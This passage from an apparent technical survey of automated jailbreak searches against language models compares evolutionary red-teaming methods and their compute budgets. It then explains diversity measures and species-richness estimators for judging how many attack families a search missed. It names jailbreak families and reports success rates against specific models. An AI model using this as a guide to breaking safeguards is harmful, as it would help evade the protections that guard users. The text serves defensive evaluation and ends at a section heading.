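The version in the last row beats the untuned attacker on all four measures. So the trade-offs apply between attackers with similar training, and more training can improve all four measures at once. But when Hu and colleagues trained on nine policies and tested on the other five, performance on the unseen policies declined once they used more than 3,000 pairs per policy.

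These figures count topics, not attack families. Duplicate removal uses embeddings of whole prompts, so it may favour new topics over new approaches.

*Jailbreak-Zero* is also a useful comparison for evolutionary methods because its basic version has no inheritance. Hu and colleagues report that it outperforms other automated methods with the same amount of computing. On HarmBench, it succeeded on 99.5% of behaviours against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, both models from 2024.

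### Islands in current tools

Some general-purpose evolutionary tools split the population into separately evolving islands. OpenEvolve, an open-source program in which a language model rewrites code or text, combines islands with a MAP-Elites grid. He et al. based one of their adaptive attacks on OpenEvolve and bypassed several kinds of defence.

Islands require only a number of islands and a migration schedule, not a list of attack styles or a distance measure between attacks. An experiment could measure their benefit by giving one large population and a set of small ones the same total number of queries, then counting the attack families in each setup.

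### What each method needs

Grids need a list of features, and each feature multiplies the number of cells. With 2,000 queries, a grid of 100 cells gets an average of 20 queries per cell. Adding a third feature with ten categories reduces the average to two. Mitra's search had about four evaluations for each of its 216 cells. Rainbow Teaming can run a much finer search because it uses far more computing. Each of its 2,000 iterations takes seven batches of model calls, one of them to the target, for a total of 14,000 batches. Each batch has 16 to 32 prompts, so a run can try 32,000 to 64,000 attacks on the target. A run usually took about two days on a large cluster.

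Methods that use distances avoid the list but need cutoffs. Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus also need a cutoff for their similarity filters. Training an attacker takes more compute at first, but the trained model can then write new attacks with little compute. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming took about 48 hours to train, compared with 112 for REINFORCE and GFlowNets, because its four attackers trained in parallel. It was not very sensitive to its settings, filling 96% to 99% of the grid on Gemma 2 9B with two, four or eight attackers and with styles reassigned every 200, 400 or 800 steps.

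| Method | What the designers supply | Approximate budget | Comparison at equal budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Risk categories, attack styles, a similarity cutoff | 14,000 batches of model calls | Not shown for PAIR |
| RainbowPlus | The same, plus a score cutoff | 1,000 iterations with 20 rewrites each | Not shown |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | Categories, styles, a classifier for each | 5,000 training steps | Yes for other trained attackers, not shown for Rainbow Teaming |
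| Mitra's strategy search | Strategies, encodings, templates | At most about 900 evaluations | No other method tested |
| Jailbreak-Zero | Safety policies, an embedding distance | 20,000 prompts per policy, five replies each | Yes, by computing |
| Species | A distance and cutoffs | 2,000 evaluations | Yes, with a plain evolutionary search |

*Jailbreak-Zero* uses 20,000 prompts for each of 14 policies and five replies to each prompt, so the target has to generate 1.4 million replies. That is practical with a small open model but expensive with a commercial one.

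Dang and colleagues ran RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming for 1,000 iterations each, but RainbowPlus writes up to 20 new prompts per iteration, so Rainbow Teaming may have made fewer queries. Running times don't show whether it did, since RainbowPlus was faster on two of the four targets and slower on the other two. On Gemma 2 9B, RainbowPlus took 8.4 hours and Rainbow Teaming took 1.2.

Of the methods in the table, only species have been compared directly with a plain evolutionary search at a fixed number of target evaluations. None of the comparisons includes strict truncation-and-copy.

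## How should the diversity of a set of attacks be measured?

The studies discussed so far report diversity as embedding distance, word overlap, or the number of clusters, topics, families or grid cells. These measures can give conflicting results for the same attacks, partly because they summarise variety differently and partly because they count different kinds of variety.

### Counting families

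Suppose a search ends with 100 successful attacks from five families, with 79, 9, 4, 4 and 4 members. This is close to the final mix in the first of Tava's three earlier runs. The simplest measure of diversity is the number of families, which is 5. It would also be 5 if each family had 20 attacks, so it does not show that one family dominates.

Entropy does show this. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attacks that belong to family *i*, the entropy is

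*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

which comes to 0.789 in the example. That figure is hard to interpret, so ecologists convert it to an effective number, *e*^*H*. This is the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy, and here it is 2.2. The inverse Simpson number, 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², gives more weight to the common families and comes to 1.6. The related Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², is the probability that two attacks drawn at random belong to different families, which is 36% here.

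The plain count and both effective numbers are Hill numbers, which have the general form

*D*(*q*) = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The order *q* sets how much rare families count. Order 0 gives the number of families, order 2 gives the inverse Simpson number, and the formula approaches *e*^*H* as *q* approaches 1. As *q* increases further, the result approaches one divided by the largest family's share, which is 1.3 in the example. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) cites a proof that only order 1 both satisfies a full set of axioms and lets researchers separate diversity within groups from diversity between them.

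The table compares the example with an even split. In the last column, five attacks from the dominant family are replaced by one attack from each of five new families.

| Measure | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 79, 9, 4, 4, 4 | 74, 9, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of families | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Effective number from entropy | 5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Inverse Simpson number | 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
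| Entropy divided by its maximum | 1 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The last row is normalised entropy, *H*/ln *K*, where *K* is the number of categories. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports it together with the Gini–Simpson index, because entropy is more sensitive to rare categories and the Gini–Simpson index to common ones. *ASPIRE* also says that normalised entropy gives a lower score to a search that misses rare categories. That is true only if *K* includes categories the search did not find. The table counts only the families found, so the score falls from 0.49 to 0.46 when the search discovers five new ones. Tava instead uses a fixed list of seven families plus "other", which would give the original example a score of 0.38.

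The number of families with at least one confirmed success is a better guide to how vulnerable the target is than either effective number. The effective numbers depend on each family's share, which mostly reflects how the search distributed its queries, and a family with four successes may be as serious a weakness as one with 79. The effective numbers are better for detecting that a search is narrowing, because they fall before any family disappears. One mistake by the judge can add a family to the plain count. The count also tends to rise with the number of attacks examined, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

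### Distances between attacks

Distances avoid the need to sort attacks into families. The most common measure is the mean pairwise embedding distance,

*d̄* = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ))

where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of attack *i* and the sum covers every pair among the *n* attacks. Tava's attack diversity retention is a ratio of such averages. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, a toolkit that implements 37 attack methods, apply the formula to the successful prompts of each method.

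An average distance becomes less sensitive to added variety as variety grows. If a large set contains *m* equally common, completely different families, the average is about 1 − 1/*m*. Going from two families to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 10 to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95. The Gini–Simpson index has the same problem. In the STAR comparison, the two attackers' nearly identical scores on this index, 94.7% and 95.5%, correspond to inverse Simpson numbers of about 19 and 22 clusters.

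An average can also hide a group of near-copies in an otherwise varied set. These can be detected with the near-duplicate share, the proportion of attacks or pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.95, Tava's three attackers started with shares of 0% to 4.5% and ended with 13% to 21%. Most attacks were still not near-duplicates, even though the attackers had lost more than a third of their spread. The measure misses paraphrases that follow the same template but fall below the cutoff.

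Other measures compare word sequences. The Jaccard distance between two attacks is

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

where *A* and *B* are the sets of, say, three-word sequences in each attack. Self-BLEU compares each attack with the rest of the set:

self-BLEU = (1/*n*) × Σ BLEU(*x*ᵢ, all other attacks)

BLEU is a score for how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts.

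Both kinds of word measure can miss convergence. In the co-trained run of Tava's second study, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour fell from 0.211 to 0.109. The average Jaccard distance for three-word sequences started at 0.95 and stayed within 4% of that value. It had almost no room to rise, and it barely responds to a shared opening, which most of the attacks came to have. Two 50-word attacks contain 48 three-word sequences each. If they share only their first four words, they have two sequences in common out of 94, and their distance is still 0.98.

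Diversity across families and diversity within them can move in opposite directions. In one of Tava's earlier runs, Σ*p*ᵢ² fell from 0.400 to 0.277, so the inverse Simpson number rose from 2.5 to 3.6 families. Meanwhile, the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacker was using several approaches more evenly but repeating each one more closely, which a measure of families alone would not have shown.

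### The effect of length

Longer attacks lie closer together in embedding space, so a set of attacks can appear to lose diversity just because the attacks get longer. Tava found this before any training, when the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. If all of an attacker's output moved into the longest third, its average distance would fall by roughly a tenth even if its approaches stayed the same.

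To allow for this, Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three bands by average length, compared the trained and untrained attackers within each band, and weighted each band by the number of the untrained attacker's pairs in it. This correction is rough because the top band has no upper limit on length. In two of the three runs, at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs fell in that band from update 11 onwards.

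A length correction can also remove real narrowing. If an attacker starts wrapping every request in the same long story, the extra length is part of the convergence. Comparing each family's share of successes within length bands helps to separate real narrowing from the effect of length. Between the first three updates and the last three, hypothetical framing rose from 11% to 66% of successes in the short band, from 14% to 70% in the middle band and from 16% to 62% in the long band. Length therefore does not explain the shift towards this family. However, Tava's software assigned each attack to the family whose short description had the nearest embedding, using the same embedding model as the distance measure. If the embeddings misrepresent how similar attacks are, the family shares and the distances could be wrong in the same way.

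### Filled cells

Grid coverage, the share of cells filled, doesn't measure how many attacks each cell holds or how strong they are. The QD-score adds up the fitness of the best attack in every filled cell, so it reflects strength but doesn't separate it from breadth. A search that fills 154 cells with attacks scoring 0.5 gets the same QD-score, 77, as one that fills 77 cells with attacks scoring 1.

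Both depend on how finely the designers divide the categories. The 11 attack styles in Wang and colleagues' *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* include slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects, all of which disguise a request by changing its surface form. A search that used only these three styles across all 14 risk categories would fill 42 of 154 cells, or 27%. If the designers merged the three into one style, the same attacks would fill 14 of 126 cells, or 11%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles could change both the scores and the size of the cells.

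The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and its coverage depends on which level is measured. It includes attacks from all eight categories, so its coverage at that level is 100%. But it guarantees only one mechanism per category, so it could cover as few as eight of the 17 mechanisms, or 47%. It assigns each attack only to its dominant mechanism, which keeps the counts from overlapping but hides attacks that combine several mechanisms.

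### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, combine effective numbers with distances. The researcher chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, and fills an *n* × *n* matrix with the similarity of every pair of attacks. Dividing the matrix by *n* gives eigenvalues λᵢ that add up to 1, and these take the place of the family shares in the entropy formula:

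Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is *n* if all the attacks are completely different and 1 if they are all identical. If similarity is 1 within a family and 0 between families, the nonzero eigenvalues are the family shares, and the score for the 79-9-4-4-4 example is again 2.2. If attacks from different families have a similarity of 0.5 instead, the score drops to 1.8.

Unlike an average distance, the Vendi score doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated families doubles. It also reflects how features combine. Suppose similarity is 1 for attacks that share both topic and style, 0.5 for those that share one, and 0 for the rest. One set is half role play about fraud and half hypotheticals about weapons. Another has equal numbers of all four combinations of these topics and styles. The average distance over all pairs, counting each attack's zero distance from itself, is 0.5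 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

Computing the score takes on the order of *n*³ steps, or *d*²*n* if each attack has an embedding of *d* numbers. For 10,000 attacks with embeddings of 384 numbers, the second count is about 700 times smaller. The similarity function must be positive semidefinite, which ensures that no eigenvalue is negative. Cosine similarity meets this condition, but a score for whether two attacks imply each other may not.

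With ordinary text embeddings, the Vendi score can be low even for a varied set, because attacks on the same behaviour share a subject. In Tava's second study, attacks were on average 0.211 apart before training. Eight attacks all that far apart would have a Vendi score of only 2.3. After 24 iterations, the co-trained attacker's average was 0.109, which would give a score of 1.6 for eight equally spaced attacks.

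The score also has versions of different orders, like the Hill numbers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because low orders are more sensitive to rare items. It recommends infinite order for detecting duplicates. A red team can therefore use a low order when looking for rare kinds of attack and infinite order when checking for takeover. Neither version measures whether the attacks work, so the score needs to be reported with a success rate.

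### One archive, four groupings

The distance measure and the grouping rule together determine what counts as a group. Shelar and Desell showed how much these choices matter by grouping the same archive of 3,139 prompts in four ways, with a cutoff of 0.10 for both distances. Their software labelled each prompt's topic based on its ancestry and its similarity to the starting questions, and they reviewed 1,492 doubtful cases by hand. A prompt is off-topic if its topic does not match its group's.

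| Distance and grouping rule | Groups | Ungrouped prompts | Largest group's share of grouped prompts | Off-topic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embeddings, chain | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Implication, leader | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Implication, chain | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

A researcher could therefore describe this archive as having 10 groups or 463. Under chain grouping, 1.7% of prompts are off topic with embeddings and 80.6% with the implication distance. Part of the gap comes from chain grouping's tendency to link unrelated prompts, since the implication figure is only 6.6% under leader grouping.

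Shelar and Desell also chose cutoffs at which about 0.5% of pairs counted as close under each distance. Under chain grouping, the largest group still held 96% of grouped prompts with implication and 14% with embeddings, so a difference in cutoff strictness does not explain the contrast.

The comparison does not show that embeddings are the better measure for red teaming. Groups score higher on the test when they match topics, and the labels came partly from another embedding model, which is likely to agree with embedding-based groups. A grouping by attack family would put role play about fraud together with role play about weapons, and some of those prompts would count as off-topic in this test.

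### Wording, strategy, harm and mechanism

Ecologists also have to choose which kind of similarity to measure. *How to partition diversity* (2014) explains that a single formula can give the effective number of genetic sequences, lineages or functional groups, depending on which measure of similarity the researcher supplies. For attacks, the main choices are similarity in wording, strategy, the harm elicited and the mechanism exploited in the target.

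A set of attacks can be varied in one respect, such as method, and narrow in another, such as consequence. He, Mitra and colleagues ran ASPIRE with four attacker models and measured the normalised entropy of the confirmed vulnerabilities. The entropy of methods was nearly the same for all four, between 0.77 and 0.79, but the entropy of consequences, such as an unauthorised payment or a stolen password, ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. Measuring methods alone would have made the four attackers look about equally broad. These figures count each combination of consequence, method and environment once, so they do not measure how often an attacker repeated a combination.

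Ordinary embeddings mix a request's topic with the attack's method. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) tries to isolate what makes an attack succeed by subtracting the embedding of the nearest failed prompt from that of the successful one. If both prompts ask for the same thing, the topic largely cancels out, and the remainder represents the change that turned a failure into a success. But if the results differ only because of randomness in how the target samples its replies, the remainder is mostly noise.

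Variety in wording is the weakest evidence of multiple vulnerabilities, because rewordings of one attack usually exploit the same weakness. It matters mainly when a defence works by recognising known prompts. Variety in harm shows what damage the target can do, but one weakness may cause all of it. Variety in mechanism matters most to a developer, because it determines how many separate problems need fixing. Strategy is only a proxy for mechanism, since role play and hypothetical framing look different but one fix might stop both.

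Some researchers classify attacks directly by mechanism. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them into four groups. Attacks in the first group exploit mismatched generalisation, where the model can handle a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. Those in the second exploit competing objectives, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Those in the third exploit a lack of robustness to small changes, and those in the fourth combine at least two of these mechanisms. The taxonomy is closer to what a developer needs than a list of styles, but people still assign attacks to groups by judgement, without observing the mechanism in the target.

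Looking inside the model could supply that observation. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several families of models, and they could tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. That is easier than telling one attack mechanism from another. *NeuroBreak* (2025) comes closer to separating mechanisms, with a tool for examining the neurons involved in refusals. An expert using it found that some attack families share one failure pathway, while rewritten instructions get past the model's safeguards by a different one. A diversity measure based on these pathways would count the families that share one as a single family. The finding comes from one expert's case study, so it is only an early sign that such groupings are possible.

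A red team can also test every attack against several defences or targets and group attacks with similar patterns of success, which needs no access to the model's internals. The results in *OpenRT* show how this might work, although Wang, Chen and colleagues compiled them to compare models and attack methods. They tested each method on ten models that accept images as well as text. The success rates of two methods, Jailbroken and Prefill, differed by an average of only 6 percentage points per model. Mousetrap, which the researchers place in the same category, differed from Prefill by an average of 45 points. Mousetrap succeeded on 97.5% of behaviours against GPT-5.2 and none against Claude Haiku 4.5, while another method, MML, succeeded on 4.5% against GPT-5.2 and 75% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

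Grouping attack methods by their results on individual behaviours would be better than grouping them by average success rates, because two methods can each break half the behaviours without breaking the same ones. Different models also differ in many ways at once, so the clearest test would train copies of one model to resist one attack family each, and record which other families stop working. If training against role play also stops hypotheticals, the two count as one weakness for that fix. The grouping depends on the fix, because a model trained to refuse almost everything would make all attacks look like one family. The red team would also need to check that each copy still answers harmless requests.

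## How can a red team estimate what its search has missed?

After sorting its successful attacks into families, a red team can count the families it has found, but coverage also depends on how many it has missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest's insects, because any sample leaves out some rare species. They estimate the number of unseen species from the number of species they have seen only once or twice.

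### Species seen once or twice

Suppose a survey catches *n* insects at random, and *f*₁ species appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next insect belongs to a new species is

*f*₁/*n*

To see why, we can set one insect aside at random and look for its species among the rest. The species will be missing only if the survey caught it exactly once, which happens with probability *f*₁/*n*. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented the method while working on German naval ciphers in the Second World War.

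The estimate needs many independent draws. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that with *N* draws, the error is at most 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*N*) with probability at least 1 − γ. For 2,000 draws and 95% confidence, that is about 11 percentage points. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the estimate for deciding when to release software, because on average it is slightly too high. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate averaged 29.3% after 25 reports, while the true figure averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of individual samples, so a single estimate can easily be too low.

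The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula for the number of unseen species. If *f*₂ species appear exactly twice, it gives about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies both estimates to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. In the paper's main example, the species are the paths that inputs can take through the program's code. After 12 hours on a widely used image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input would take a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. Chao's formula gave about 1,430 unseen paths, so by that estimate the fuzzer had found 78% of the total.

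After 24 hours, the estimated share had risen to 98%, which implies a total of about 5,200 paths. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the 24-hour estimate was nearly 200 too low. The 12-hour estimate of about 6,370 was probably far too high. Böhme also cautions that such figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer can produce from its starting files and mutations.

### Why copying hides the gaps

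These estimates fail inside a converged attack search because copied families no longer appear only once. Suppose a search starts with 100 successful prompts, each from a different family. Because every family appears once, Good–Turing gives a 100% chance that another prompt would belong to a new family. The search then keeps 20 prompts and makes five copies of each. No family appears only once, so the estimate falls to zero. Chao's formula also gives zero unseen families, although the search has just discarded 80.

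Counting every prompt in the run's records, instead of only the current population, does not solve the problem. The 80 discarded families still count as seen once, but the search keeps adding copies of the others. After 2,000 prompts, the Good–Turing estimate is 80/2,000, or 4%, and it keeps falling as long as the search repeats itself. Chao's formula overestimates instead. With 80 families seen once, the version used when none have been seen twice gives a total of more than 3,000 families.

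The Good–Turing estimator gives the probability that the search that produced the sample will find a new family next. That probability is low for a converged search, even if the target has many other weaknesses.

Running the same search for longer may not help. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows that repeated testing and repair will eventually remove a weakness if the chances of doing so in each round add up to infinity. The same reasoning applies to finding a family. If the chance of finding it in round *t* is 1/*t* from the second round onwards, the search is certain to find it, but if convergence reduces this chance to 1/*t*², the search has a 50% chance of never finding it.

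Fuzzers that learn from feedback also violate the assumption of independent draws. They keep inputs that reach new code and mutate them, so later inputs depend on earlier ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators greatly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers, because the probability of finding a particular error rises over time. A tester who relied on these estimators might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

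Researchers have not settled how far such dependence distorts estimates of the total. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which estimates of the total reachable code were systematically too low. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), by most of the same researchers, states that existing estimators are often too high. The first paper proposes testing the rule that an estimate can be trusted when the number of code elements seen once equals the number seen twice. Truncation-and-copy would satisfy that rule after one generation, because no families would have been seen only once or only twice.

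### Ten runs as ten samples

A red team can avoid the effect of copying by counting the runs that produced each family instead of the prompts. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain the equivalent method in ecology, where researchers often record only whether each trap or plot contained a species. The method requires the traps to be independent of one another but not the animals inside them, so it suits species that live in flocks or herds. In red teaming, each independent run takes the place of a trap, and a family counts once per run whether the run produced one copy or 99.

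If *T* runs find *S* families, of which *Q*₁ appear in exactly one run and *Q*₂ in exactly two, the estimated total is

*S* + ((*T* − 1)/*T*) × *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂)

Suppose ten runs find 12 families, six of them in only one run and three in exactly two. The estimate is 12 + 0.9 × 36/6 = 17.4, so the runs have found at most about 69% of the families within their reach.

The formula gives a lower bound because Chao derived it from an inequality, which becomes an equality when every family has the same chance of turning up in a run. If some families are much harder to find than others, more are missing than the formula suggests. For example, suppose there are 50 further families, each with a 1% chance of turning up in any run. On average, ten runs would find about five of these once and miss about 45. The results could look just like those in the earlier example, although the true total would be far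 above 17.4.

With so few runs, the estimate is also imprecise. The usual approximate 95% interval is 13 to 43 families. Small changes in how the team groups attacks also change the estimate a great deal, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Families found | In one run only | In exactly two | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 17.4 |
| One family seen in a single run is a judging error | 11 | 5 | 3 | 14.8 |
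| Two families from different single runs are really one | 11 | 4 | 4 | 12.8 |
| One family seen in two runs is really two families | 13 | 8 | 2 | 27.4 |

Judging errors are a serious risk here because a false success can create a family that appears only once. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attempts succeed, only about 14% of the flagged replies are real successes. People should therefore check every family that appears in only one or two runs before the team applies the formula.

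Good–Turing also works with runs, giving *Q*₁/*T* = 0.6 as the expected number of new families in an eleventh run. This is not the probability of finding a new family, because one run can find several. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates the difference with an imaginary program. One input reaches a long untested section of code, raising the number of code elements seen once from 4 to 1,021. After 100 inputs, Good–Turing therefore gives 1,021/100 = 10.21, which is too large to be a probability.

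An alternative to Good–Turing uses the share of inputs that contain at least one element found in no other input. In tests on real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. If the six families in the red-teaming example came from four of the ten runs, this method would give a 40% chance that the next run finds a new family.

A formula in Böhme's paper predicts what further testing would add. Applied to the example, it predicts about 3.5 new families from ten more runs. At the 2,000 evaluations per run that Shelar and Desell used, those runs would take another 20,000 evaluations.

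A team that recalculates its estimate after every run and stops as soon as the result looks good will tend to stop on a lucky result. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound on the probability that the next task reveals a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The bound remains valid however often a developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a bound based on Good–Turing, even when the Good–Turing bound made no allowance for repeated checking.

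The basic version of this method assumes that developers draw tasks independently from the same distribution as real use, so a red team cannot apply it to successive prompts in an evolving search but could apply it to a series of independent runs. When the tasks come from ordinary users, the bound covers the risk in ordinary use, not what a determined attacker could elicit.

### What shared settings hide

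Even a perfect estimate from repeated runs covers only the attack families that those runs could have found. A family with no chance of appearing in any run adds nothing to *Q*₁ or *Q*₂, however many runs the team makes. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about fuzzers, which cannot find bugs in code outside their search space.

Different runs can all miss the same family of attacks because the rewriting model never produces it, or produces it only from seeds that the team did not include, or because the judge scores its successes as failures. Shelar and Desell's runs shared their starting questions and their rewriting model, so an estimate from them would apply only to that setup.

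A team can reduce the problem by drawing the seeds and the rewriting model at random for each run. Chao's formula allows some families to be easier to find than others, but it assumes that each family has the same chance of being found in every run. Random draws meet this assumption because, before the draw, every run has the same chance of using each model. They therefore fit the formula better than making five runs with one model and five with another. The estimate still misses families that none of the available models can write.

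Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how badly shared gaps can distort an estimate. He used capture-recapture, the method from which Chao's formula for runs developed, to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from logs. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

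Two of Theodoro's logs relied on relays that failed at the same time, so they tended to lose the same actions. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions. When he added a record of what the agents had changed by the end, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277. In his simulations of other faults, the output gave no sign that an estimate was wrong. Ten attack searches that use the same rewriting model would similarly tend to miss the same attacks.

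### Comparison with human red teams

People who look for attacks by hand can provide the different kind of record that helped Theodoro. If a search finds *n*₁ families, people find *n*₂, and *m* families are on both lists, Chapman's version of the capture-recapture estimate is

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

If the search finds 12 families, people find 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 13 × 11/7 − 1, or about 19.4. The two lists together contain 16 families, so about three are missing from both.

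The formula assumes that the two methods find families independently. If some families are easy for both methods to find, or if people start from the search's results, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If people and software have different strengths, the overlap can be too small and the estimate too high. With only two shared families and lists of the same length, the estimate in the example would rise to 46.7.

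The human competition that Nasr and colleagues reported shows that their population-based search missed attacks, but estimating how many attack families both missed would also require knowing how many both found. Theodoro cites a related use of language models by Hirashima, who applied capture-recapture to security audits of web applications. The overlap between findings from several "lenses" on the same application indicates how complete the audit is.

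### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of families found against the number of queries. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) considers stopping a fuzzer when its rate of discovery falls below a threshold, such as ten new branches of code every 15 minutes. For an attack search, that rule could end a run that has converged prematurely, because such a run also stops finding new families.

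Plotting the total number of families found over several runs, one after another, helps distinguish premature convergence from a shortage of weaknesses. If the curve flattens within each run but rises again when the next one begins, the runs are converging too soon. In the ten-run example, the curve averaged over every possible order of the runs still rises by 0.6 families at the tenth run, the same as the Good–Turing estimate.

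*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses discovery curves to test language-model agents. The tester tries a sequence of attack strategies, and the curve shows the probability of at least one jailbreak by each point in the sequence. The area under the curve is larger when jailbreaks come sooner, so two methods with the same final success rate can get different scores. The curve records only the first success, so a red team that wants to measure coverage would have to keep searching after it and count new families.

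Comparing results at only one large budget can hide differences in how often behaviours break. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a behaviour with a 3% success rate per attempt has about a 95% chance of breaking at least once in 100 attempts. A count of broken behaviours after 100 attempts therefore barely distinguishes it from a behaviour that breaks half the time. The difference is obvious after ten attempts, when the chances are 26% and 99.9%.

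Predicting success rates beyond the tested number of attempts depends heavily on assumptions. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts how success rates grow as a tester makes more attempts at each request. The basic model assumes that every request eventually succeeds, so the success rate approaches 100%. If a share π of requests can never succeed, the rate instead levels off at 1 − π. A tester may not be able to tell which assumption is right from the results of a small budget.

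The number of failure types may not have a clear limit. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assumes that the number of recurring failure types in one application grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed. If it grew at that maximum rate, every tenfold increase in observed failures would add the same number of types, and the total would keep rising. The paper notes that testing this assumption requires measuring how many types appear in samples of different sizes, because final counts are not enough.

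### Restarts that exclude known families

A red team can also restart the search with a rule that gives no credit for attack families it has already found. Any family the new search finds is one the first search missed. Finding none is weaker evidence that the first search missed nothing, because the new search may have had too few queries or a rewriting model that cannot produce other families.

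The retraining in *Active Attacks* and the strategy dictionary of He and colleagues already push attackers away from known attacks in a similar way. Leaving the target unchanged is better for measuring coverage, because training it can affect several attack families at once or create new weaknesses. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports how far each discovery is from the seeds, public benchmarks and known attack families, and those distances could be used to define the exclusion rule.

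The rule has to match attacks by family, not just by wording. But if it is too broad, it excludes unfamiliar attacks that resemble known ones. The team also shouldn't combine these restarts with ordinary runs in Chao's formula, because the rule changes each family's chance of appearing.

### Planted weaknesses

A more direct test of a search is to plant weaknesses in a copy of the target and count how many it finds. The people who run the search should not know what the weaknesses are. If the search finds 12 of 20, its recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%.

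*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes software engineering experiments in which Briand and colleagues put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each of four requirements documents and asked professionals to inspect the documents. Because the researchers knew how many defects each document contained, they could check capture-recapture estimates against the true number. Attanayake and colleagues plan an equivalent check for fuzzers, using generated programs in which they know how much code an input can reach.

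*CascadeLedger* (2026) applies the idea to systems that combine several language models. Checking the recorded events found 67% of the faults that the researchers had injected. When the software also reran a sample of decisions with hidden information changed, it found 98%. The researchers could measure how many faults each method missed only because they had injected the faults themselves.

The share of planted weaknesses that a search finds can depend on how many are planted together. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in code. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of flaws when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. A red team that plants one weakness at a time could therefore overestimate the share its search would find in a target with several. This is a particular risk for a converging search, which may find any of the weaknesses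 when it is planted alone but only the easiest when several are present.

Planted weaknesses may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. If a team knows only role-play attacks well enough to plant weaknesses to them, high recall is weak evidence that the search can find unfamiliar types of attack. Planting weaknesses of varying difficulty, including some outside the search's list of attack styles, would make the test more informative.

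### Retesting after a fix

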